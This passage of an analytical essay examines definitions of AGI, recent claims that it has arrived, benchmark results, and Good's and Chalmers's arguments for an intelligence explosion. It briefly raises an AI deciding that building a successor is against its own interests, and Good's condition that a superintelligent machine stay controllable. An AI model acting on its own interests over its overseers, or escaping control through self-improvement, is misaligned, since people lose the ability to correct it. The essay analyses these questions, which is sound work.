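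Majumdar concludes that the statement "this system is AGI" is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how performance is measured, and the limits on computation, time and tools. Majumdar then defines AGI as meeting nine conditions under those specifications, including breadth, learning within a task and coping with small changes to that task.

This much is sound, and one of Majumdar's theorems explains the scoring example. If anyone may choose how to weight the tasks, the lowest average they can produce is the score on the weakest task. Putting all the weight on one ability lowers the example system's score from 118 to 20.

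The more ambitious results are weaker. To prove that a system can be AGI under one mix of tasks and not under another, Majumdar uses two mixes of one task each, one that the system does well and one that it does badly. Nobody would accept a single task as a test of general intelligence, so the proof leaves open whether the same can happen with two broad and reasonable mixes.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as AGI. But the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. As with any pass mark, small changes affect only borderline cases. If a definition allows failure on 10% of tasks, a system that fails none of them keeps its status unless more than 10% of the test changes, while a system that already fails 9% can lose it after a change of little more than 1%.

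Majumdar's theorem about robustness is false as stated. According to the theorem, a system fails the robustness condition if some alteration makes it significantly worse at any share of the tasks, however small. But if the condition allows a system to get significantly worse at up to 10% of tasks, a system that does so at 5% still meets it. The proof works only when the tolerance is zero.

Majumdar concludes that no computable procedure can certify AGI, even one that a system runs on itself, and that any plan for recursive self-improvement that relies on such certificates is ill-posed. The argument uses Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding from any program's code whether it behaves in a given way. The theorem applies equally to playing good chess, yet people still find out which programs play well by letting them play. Testers can likewise run an AI system on a fixed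 list of tasks with a time limit. If the list is too long, a random sample of 1,000 tasks will usually give the success rate to within about 3 percentage points. A laboratory that wants to build a better successor needs this kind of evidence, not a method that works for every possible program.

Majumdar is right that a claim about AGI needs a stated set of tasks and conditions. Many ordinary words are also incomplete on their own. "Tall" means little without a comparison group, but people use it successfully because the context usually supplies one.

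### A destination with unclear borders

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answers complaints about vagueness by comparing AGI to a region with unclear borders. Such a region can still be a clear destination from far away, and disputes about its border grow as one gets closer. Someone driving from Hamburg to the Alps, for example, does not need to know which foothill is the first Alp. If Irving is right, people should expect the present disputes as AI gets close to AGI, and these disputes do not show that the term never meant anything.

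Helen Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, uses a similar picture but draws the opposite conclusion. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When each AI program did one thing, such as filtering spam, those ideas were all far off and the term gave a useful direction. She thinks today's best systems are inside the cloud, meeting some people's definitions and falling well short of others', so listeners now imagine quite different things when they hear the term.

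Her explanation is that AI has a jagged profile of abilities. If it had advanced evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Since it did not, years could pass between meeting one definition and meeting the next. This limits Irving's analogy, which works best if the possible borders lie close together.

The analogy also undermines an argument in Huxiu that the dispute proves AGI has not arrived, since its arrival would end the dispute. Disagreement does suggest that no system clearly meets every definition, but a system could still meet several.

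### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft needed a clear definition of AGI because money depended on it. When Microsoft first invested, in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract later became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI in almost the same way as OpenAI's charter.

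OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide when the company had built an AGI system. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". OpenAI's six directors could therefore have ended Microsoft's access to the new technology on the basis of a definition that included no test.

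A 2023 agreement added a financial test, according to documents that The Information reported on and Willison quotes. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but it depends on prices and customers as well as on what a system can do. The systems also only had to be able to generate the profit, so someone would still have had to judge whether a forecast was credible.

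In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasted until 2030. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including post-AGI models, so it had less to lose from a declaration than before. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put the revenue share at roughly 20% and said it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use. In a joint statement with Microsoft on February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition and the process remained the same, without explaining either.

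Two months later, the companies changed the terms again. Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) infer from the quoted phrase that the clause is gone.

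Fletcher and Khan observe that a contractual threshold changes both companies' incentives even if the technology stays the same, and that it may reward delay and ambiguity. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2025 that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, but at that time it would have had very large implications for Microsoft. These came from the contract, not from anything a new system could do, and the companies removed them by agreeing on dates.

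### Narrower milestones

Toner would stop using the term AGI. She thinks people who expect AI to change the world abruptly should name the ability that would cause the change. For example, fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, AI as adaptable as humans could cause massive and permanent job losses, and AI that no longer needed people to supply its energy and chips could dispense with them. People who only want to say that AI still has far to go can say that, or speak of superintelligence, which is also a fuzzy idea but is still far enough away to indicate a direction.

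Todd also recommends more precise terms, including automated coding, automated AI research, and AI that does most economically important remote work for no more than a skilled person costs. Such milestones settle several choices, including whom the AI is compared with and on which tasks. AI Futures' Automated Coder, for example, is compared with an AGI project's software staff on the work they do. A prediction about it is also easier to prove wrong than one about AGI.

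A narrower term can still lack a clear definition, though. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* reports that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" and that he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later set the goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would "define what that means" at that point.

Another proposed replacement is "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky defined as AI that could cause social and economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Todd likes that the term includes a system that is brilliant at science but unable to do most other jobs. He objects that it doesn't indicate which abilities would be transformative. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a further doubt, that a system's effects depend on how people adopt it, so nobody can know them when it is released.

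The best reason to keep the word "AGI" is that generality matters in itself. Programmers can look for other work if AI automates only programming, but a system that can do nearly every job can also do the next one they try. Todd's distinction between AI as a tool and AI as additional workers depends on this breadth. A list of separate milestones can miss it, although Toner's "as adaptable as humans" comes close to capturing it. The word is also well established. Todd notes that almost all searches are for "AI" and "AGI" and that the alternatives have not caught on, although by his figures only about 10% of the public know what "AGI" stands for.

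"AGI" is therefore still useful as a name for a broad ambition, but it works badly in arguments about recursive self-improvement, because self-improvement depends on a system's skill at AI research rather than the range of tasks it can do.

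## Has AGI been achieved?

In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra was trained on Nvidia's chips. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Anyone checking their claims must therefore choose a definition, and the answer depends heavily on that choice.

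### Who says yes

Huang has twice claimed that AGI has been achieved. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to Fortune (2026), adding that the company would not have to keep its value. *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) explains that Huang was thinking of an agent that creates a briefly popular app. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at 0%. A system could pass Fridman's test with one lucky product, so passing it is little evidence of the range of things the system can do.

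On September 6, three days after Astra's release, Huang posted "AGI has arrived". Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes the whole post, which mentions the roughly 100,000 Nvidia processors used in training and another 400,000 to come but doesn't define AGI. Fox Business adds that Huang and Nvidia have defined it as getting top scores on professional and standardised tests in a range of fields. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, notes Nvidia's commercial interest in the idea that more chips bring more intelligence. In September 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. This commercial interest doesn't disprove Huang's claim, but his post offers no evidence for it.

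In the spring, Brockman told an interviewer that he was "basically 70 to 80% there", and that AI would soon manage almost any intellectual task on a computer. At Astra's launch he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. His main evidence was that Astra can operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, so programmers no longer have to write a special connection for each program.

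His other remarks were more cautious. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying only that it would be "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide. Before the launch, he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that he expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross most people's threshold, a claim that is hard to disprove because it covers three models and most people's definitions.

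Others think AGI arrived earlier. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He and Peter Norvig of Stanford University had argued this in 2023, on the grounds that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in a 2026 Nature essay that AI had already reached human-level intelligence.

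Unusually, the research firm Forrester published its criteria in advance, in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools, and it expected four stages, beginning with "competent" AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra has reached that stage. Forrester rates Astra's tool-building highly because it wrote its own software libraries to solve unfamiliar games. It calls collaboration "the thin leg" and judges that Astra's learning only just qualifies, since Astra loses what it has learned at the end of each run.

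But Forrester's first stage requires a system to work effectively only "within a specific domain under close supervision". This conflicts with the firm's own definition, which requires software to act autonomously across domains. Astra may meet the criteria for stage one, as Forrester claims, but those criteria describe a capable assistant, and most other definitions of AGI require more.

### Who says no, or not yet

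The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test produced Astra's most publicised score, does not accept that the score proves AGI. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result meaningful progress but says the foundation is "not claiming that it is AGI". The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Still, Chollet judged progress to be twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his forecast for AGI closer, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

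The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Astra is a genuine advance and welcomes the way it builds symbolic models of unfamiliar games, an approach he has recommended for years. He doubts that this ability is robust, and expects Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue more broadly that claims of AGI confuse benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world.

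Before Astra existed, Todd said that AGI had not been achieved. He thought AI was still worse than almost all humans at managing projects that last more than a couple of days, navigating websites, dealing with people who try to cheat it, and learning from experience over more than about a week. Part of this list is now out of date. Astra is much better at using computers, and the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who had early access to it, said that it could work on one job for several days. But it is still weak at long-term learning. Huxiu observes that Astra invents a useful notation for each game but discards it afterwards, carrying nothing over to the next task.

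Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years", as Todd reports. Bauschard (2026) writes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities at a reasonably consistent level, so a system that excels in one area but fails in another would not qualify. Hassabis has also proposed testing originality by training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it can develop general relativity.

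OpenAI's executives did not agree either. According to Huxiu, chief executive Sam Altman told TIME that the company was not quite there, about a week before Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Huxiu adds that Altman expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. The day before the launch, he promised "much, much, much more capable models" soon in an interview with Axios (2026). Altman also doubts that the word is useful. AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release* reports that he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while 吴 writes that he did not go quite that far and called it extremely ill-defined.

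### What the two ARC-AGI-3 scores measure

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from the same games, but the harnesses differed in what Astra could remember between moves.

With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. It loses the rest of its reasoning after each request and has to reconstruct its plan from the notes. Astra's score of 62.7% with this harness therefore measures both how well it can explore a game and how well it can record everything it will need later. Astra scored 99.9% with the other harness, called a provider adapter, which uses OpenAI's own memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

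ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, and at least 96.7% with the adapter, even at the no-reasoning setting. This suggests that Astra's main difficulty with the standard harness was keeping track of what it had worked out.

Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. The standard harness treats all companies' models alike, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The adapter seems fairer in at least one respect for comparing AI with people, because a human player does not forget the plan after every move. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games.

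Other companies' models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, all from November 2026. Faisal says GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter to get its perfect score.

A high score on one test of general reasoning does not prove that a model will do well on the next. On the same list, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, although both tests come from the same designers and draw on the same basic knowledge. Today's best models could likewise score poorly on ARC-AGI-4, which Bauschard says will focus on invention.

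### Professional work and computer use

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on a wider range of tasks. The table compares Astra with OpenAI's previous flagship model and the best Claude model OpenAI lists for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics with answers that can be checked | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% |
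| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer, with credit for partly finished tasks | 65.7% | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 53.6% | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | Not given | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |

吴 concludes that Astra rivals or surpasses people when the rules are clear and the answer is checkable, but still often fails in long processes with vague goals. The scores fit that conclusion but are weak evidence for it. Each benchmark's designers chose how hard to make the tasks, so 41.4% on AutomationBench and 97.6% on FrontierMath do not show that office work is harder for Astra than mathematics. The scores are also not percentages of human ability, so without office workers' scores on the same tasks, nobody can tell whether 41.4% is above or below the human level.

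The results conflict with Brockman's spring prediction of an AI that could manage almost any intellectual task on a computer. Astra earned less than three-quarters of the available credit on OSWorld 2.0 and failed most of AutomationBench. It is faster than its predecessor, though, taking about 40 minutes per OSWorld task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with 75.

Indices that combine many benchmarks give different measures of how large an advance Astra was. Pixel Magazine reports that Epoch AI, a research group, ranked it first among 268 models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 66. The Next Web reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it, including lowering Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score by almost ten points.

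Most of these benchmarks involve no physical work. Artificial Analysis tested it in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which gave general-purpose language models ten tasks to complete by controlling a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a model that is not a specialised robot controller, but a 39% failure rate would be too high for most physical jobs.

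### Time horizons and reliability

Another way to measure progress is by the length of the tasks a system can complete. METR, an AI evaluation group, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of which involve software. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

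Huxiu's figures for GPT-6 are about 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. The hours refer to how long the task would take a person, and the model may finish much sooner. METR uses an S-shaped curve in which each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by the same factor. The two figures are enough to reconstruct such a curve:

- From 70 minutes to 12 hours is a factor of 10.3, or about 3.4 doublings.
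- The odds of success fall from 4 to 1 (80%) to 1 to 1 (50%), so each doubling multiplies them by about 0.66.
- For a task that takes a person a 40-hour week, the curve gives a success rate of about 33%.
- For 99% reliability, the task would have to be so short that a person could do it in about 20 seconds.

The last two values lie well outside the range of the two reported figures, so they are only rough illustrations. They show why the same model can seem very useful to one user and too unreliable to another. A programmer who can test the result and try again if it is wrong benefits from the 12-hour horizon, but someone who has to trust the first answer needs a much higher success rate.

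Models can also be unreliable on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, all developed from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a correct result required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants of the question. Occasional slips could produce a drop this large, since a system that is right 97% of the time gets five answers in a row right only 86% of the time. But the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of them, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

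Managing a business involves long tasks and many chances to make mistakes. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, after the AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately. One shop is weak evidence, and many new businesses run by people also lose money, but most shopkeepers would avoid these mistakes.

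### What the mathematical proofs show

The strongest evidence that AI can exceed human ability comes from mathematics. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186; the best previous bound was 240. It also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years.

Unreleased systems achieved more. Within days of Huang's post, OpenAI announced that an internal model more capable than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Astra then formalized the proof so that a computer could check it. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*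 (2026). In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the two VP ≠ VNP proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

These proofs show that AI can do more than repeat its training data, since nobody had solved the problems before. They are much weaker evidence of generality. Mathematics is only one domain, and it suits AI unusually well because computers can check formal proofs, which lets developers run a system any number of times and keep an attempt that works. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025 on the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add no points.

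The AGI Society also points out that an internal model, not Astra, produced the Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof does not show what Astra can do. Nobody has tested a single system that combines the internal model's mathematics, Astra's computer skills and a third system's control of a robot. The proofs do suggest that the best unreleased models are ahead of the public ones, so a verdict on Astra does not cover everything that OpenAI has.

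Whether the proofs count as invention is less clear. According to Bauschard, Knoop regards invention as the main remaining gap. Bauschard describes it as coming up with new concepts and research programmes, not just reaching goals inside a given environment. Solving a long-open conjecture may well require new concepts, so the proofs have narrowed this gap. But mathematicians had already posed the questions, while Hassabis's test requires a machine to formulate general relativity itself, which nobody had done in 1910.

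### Older tests and a bet

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. In Turing's imitation game, a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. In the Lovelace Test, it has to create something that its designers cannot explain from the machine's design. The coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nilsson's employment test requires machines to do the jobs that people are paid for.

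The comparison's evidence on the imitation game comes from earlier GPT models, not Astra. The AGI Society says that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed, and concludes that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. The comparison is therefore more useful for identifying missing evidence than for deciding whether AGI has been achieved.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms of a bet that Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made at the end of 2024, using a ten-task test they devised. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. At those stakes, the bet is good value for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91%.

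Seven of the tasks are things that skilled people do:

- follow a new film and explain its characters and plot
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
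- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

The other three tasks are to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and make a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, all with little or no human help. Eight successes are required, so even an AI that completes all seven ordinary tasks must also complete at least one of these. Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence more than AGI. That objection is reasonable, because most people never come close to a Nobel-level discovery, and nobody doubts their general intelligence.

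On September 3, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Since then, OpenAI has produced a computer-checkable version of its local smoothing proof, which it had the day after its models found the proof. This is close to one of the tasks, although that task covers "any published proof", which is much broader. The autumn's mathematical results also make a Nobel-level discovery seem less remote. The bet refers to "AI systems" in the plural, so if the judges let different systems do different tasks, Brundage could win without any one system being general.

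### The verdict, definition by definition

The working definition of AGI in *From AGI to ASI* is a system that matches the median human at most cognitive tasks, and today's best systems probably meet it. The median person cannot translate Japanese, write software or draft a contract, so a system that does these things fairly well outperforms that person on a large share of cognitive tasks. The best models answer at least 96% of easy questions correctly. They have weaknesses in memory, perception and consistency, but the definition doesn't require them to match the median human at every task. Someone who also requires human-level reliability on everyday tasks could still reasonably say that AGI has not been achieved.

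Frontier models largely meet the definition of AGI that Fox Business attributes to Huang and Nvidia, which is achieving top scores on professional exams. But this is a poor definition of general intelligence. As Mitchell pointed out, a machine that passes the bar exam may not be able to do the related things a human lawyer can.

**Learning as efficiently as a human.** Astra reached human efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, but ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can acquire, and nobody has shown human efficiency across that range. Chollet's formula also counts the knowledge and experience a system needed to get there, which nobody can calculate exactly. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet, and by that standard current models still learn inefficiently.

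Today's models clearly reach Level 1, "Emerging", on Google DeepMind's scale of AGI. Level 2 requires them to match the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, and nobody can check this without an agreed list of tasks and human results for each. It is plausible that they match skilled adults on short tasks, but doubtful that they do on projects that take weeks.

Google DeepMind's framework of ten faculties has no single pass mark, but the available evidence suggests that AI models have uneven abilities. According to Huxiu's summary, the researchers considered frontier models in March 2026 better than most people at mathematics and remembering facts, but worse at learning from new experience, keeping track of long conversations and understanding social situations. A system with those weaknesses lacks the full generality of human intelligence. Nobody can say whether Astra has closed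 these gaps until testers compare it with a representative sample of people.

**The ten-domain AGI score.** Current systems almost certainly do not meet this definition. A system needs 100%, and GPT-5 scored 57%, including zero for long-term memory storage. Brockman told Stratechery that it does not matter whether a system stores memories in its weights or writes them in a "scratchpad". He is right for many users, but Hendrycks and colleagues say such workarounds hide a weakness. The visual errors in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that current systems would also lose points for perception.

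**Universal intelligence.** Legg and Hutter set no threshold for AGI, and nobody can compute a system's exact score, so there is nothing to check.

Nobody has shown that any system meets the standard in OpenAI's charter, which is to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for Astra, which leaves the question open. If physical work counts, no system meets the standard, given how often the best model failed with the simulated humanoid. For desk work, the scores on AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam make it unlikely that Astra could replace most workers without supervision, and employment figures do not yet suggest that it has. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff, although employment among people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was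 19% lower than expected.

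## Why would successive generations of AI lead to superintelligence?

The case for superintelligence through iterative improvement depends on whether a more intelligent system is also better at designing intelligent systems, and by how much. Whether any present system counts as AGI does not affect the argument. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965. The philosopher David Chalmers divided it into premises in 2010, which made its possible flaws much easier to see.

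### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers left out this condition when he quoted the passage, but it appears in the opening of Chollet's essay, as reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*.

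Good believed that designers needed to understand more about the human brain or human thought before this could happen, and he offered a theory of how the brain represents meaning and memories.

Good's argument has two gaps. An ultraintelligent machine is already superintelligent by the usual definition, so he explains what might happen after superintelligence but not how AI would get there from human level. He also moves quickly from "better than people at designing machines" to "able to design a machine better than itself".

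*The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) closes the second gap by explaining why a machine that is better than people at designing machines can design one better than itself. If people designed the first machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design, and a better designer can improve on that. But this doesn't establish the size of the improvement, which the rest of the argument depends on.

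### Equivalence and extension

Chalmers closes the first gap by starting at human level. His argument has three premises:

1. **Equivalence.** There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
2. **Extension.** If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. **Amplification.** If there is, there will soon be AI far above that level, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

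Together, Chalmers's premises imply superintelligence. He defines their timing loosely, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within 30 years.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war or a ban on the research would be a defeater. An advanced AI might also decide that building a successor was against its interests. Chalmers thought motives of this kind, in people or machines, were the most likely obstacle to superintelligence.

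The clause does not protect the argument from every failure. For example, the third premise would be false if no mind could be much more intelligent than a human. Shortages are harder to classify, and Chalmers admits that a lack of resources could count as either a defeater or a missing ability. Counting a shortage of chips as a defeater would be a large exception for today's AI. AI stalling for lack of chips would then not refute Chalmers, but he would have shown only that AI would reach superintelligence if it had enough chips.

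Chalmers gives two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to match its intelligent behavior. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it much faster by planning. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the second argument. Intelligent life may evolve extremely rarely, and any beings able to wonder about this would still live somewhere it had evolved. Both arguments matter less now, because language models were developed by a different method and probably match the median human at most cognitive tasks.

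To support the extension premise, Chalmers defines an extendible method as a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process so that it produces geniuses. Simulating a brain isn't clearly extendible either, since a more accurate simulation of an average brain would still have average intelligence. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training, and they have done both for years.

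The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) answered that a small extension is enough for this step. But his own definitions require a large one, from the level of an average person to above that of the most intelligent person. AI has already covered that range in mathematics, going in about three years from GPT-4's modest results to proofs that had eluded the best mathematicians. Long-term memory improved far less over the same period, so the premise looks safe for some abilities and uncertain for others.

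### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose designers build the most intelligent system they can, and it is 10% more intelligent than they are. According to the thesis, it can design a system 10% more intelligent than the best they could build, which means 10% more intelligent than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on.

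The gains then compound. After ten generations the system is 1.1 to the tenth power, or about 2.6, times as intelligent as at the start, and after fifty generations it is about 117 times as intelligent. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase, 49 generations are enough, so Chalmers only needs the thesis to hold for that long and for one type of system.

But the thesis could fail. Chalmers himself describes a case in which a gain of 10% leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation still builds a better one, yet the total never gets much above 1.21 times the starting level. The total also levels off if the gains shrink much more slowly, as in the middle column below, where each gain is nine-tenths as large as the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on).

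| Generations | Gain stays at 10% | Gain shrinks by a tenth each time | Gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.48 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.88 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 2.64 | 1.21 |
| No limit | Grows for ever | 2.65 | 1.21 |

The first two columns are hard to tell apart over the first five generations, especially if nobody can measure intelligence precisely, but by the fiftieth generation they differ by a factor of 44. A few successful rounds of self-improvement would therefore be weak evidence about where the process ends.

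Growth without limit isn't enough either. If successive gains are 10%, half of 10%, a third of 10% and so on, the total never levels off, but a hundredfold increase takes about 60 billion billion generations. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, makes a similar point about a savings account, which grows exponentially at 1% interest without its owner ever experiencing a "wealth explosion". The time each generation takes also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrink fast enough and the gains add up without limit.

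Chalmers expects the gains to grow. He thinks a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next increase well over 10%. If the first gain were 10% and each later gain were a tenth larger than the one before, a hundredfold increase would take 20 generations, instead of the 49 needed if every gain were 10%.

McDermott objected that the gains could keep shrinking. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum size for every step, which rules out such a series. The reply is correct but settles very little, because the dispute is over whether steps of that size will keep coming. Chalmers accepts this. He was answering 26 commentaries, about seven of which he counted as wholeheartedly sceptical, and was disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

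### Is there a single quantity to increase?

Calling a system "10% more intelligent" assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that can be measured on a scale. Today's systems are much better at some tasks than at others, so there may be no such quantity, in which case the calculation above doesn't describe anything real.

Chalmers has a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence", so it doesn't depend on whether the word refers to anything. It assumes there is an ability G, perhaps programming, such that systems with more of G can create systems with proportionately more of it. It also assumes that people can create a system with more of G than they have, and that some ability H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rises when G rises far enough. If all this is true, G will increase explosively over successive generations of systems, and H will increase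 too.

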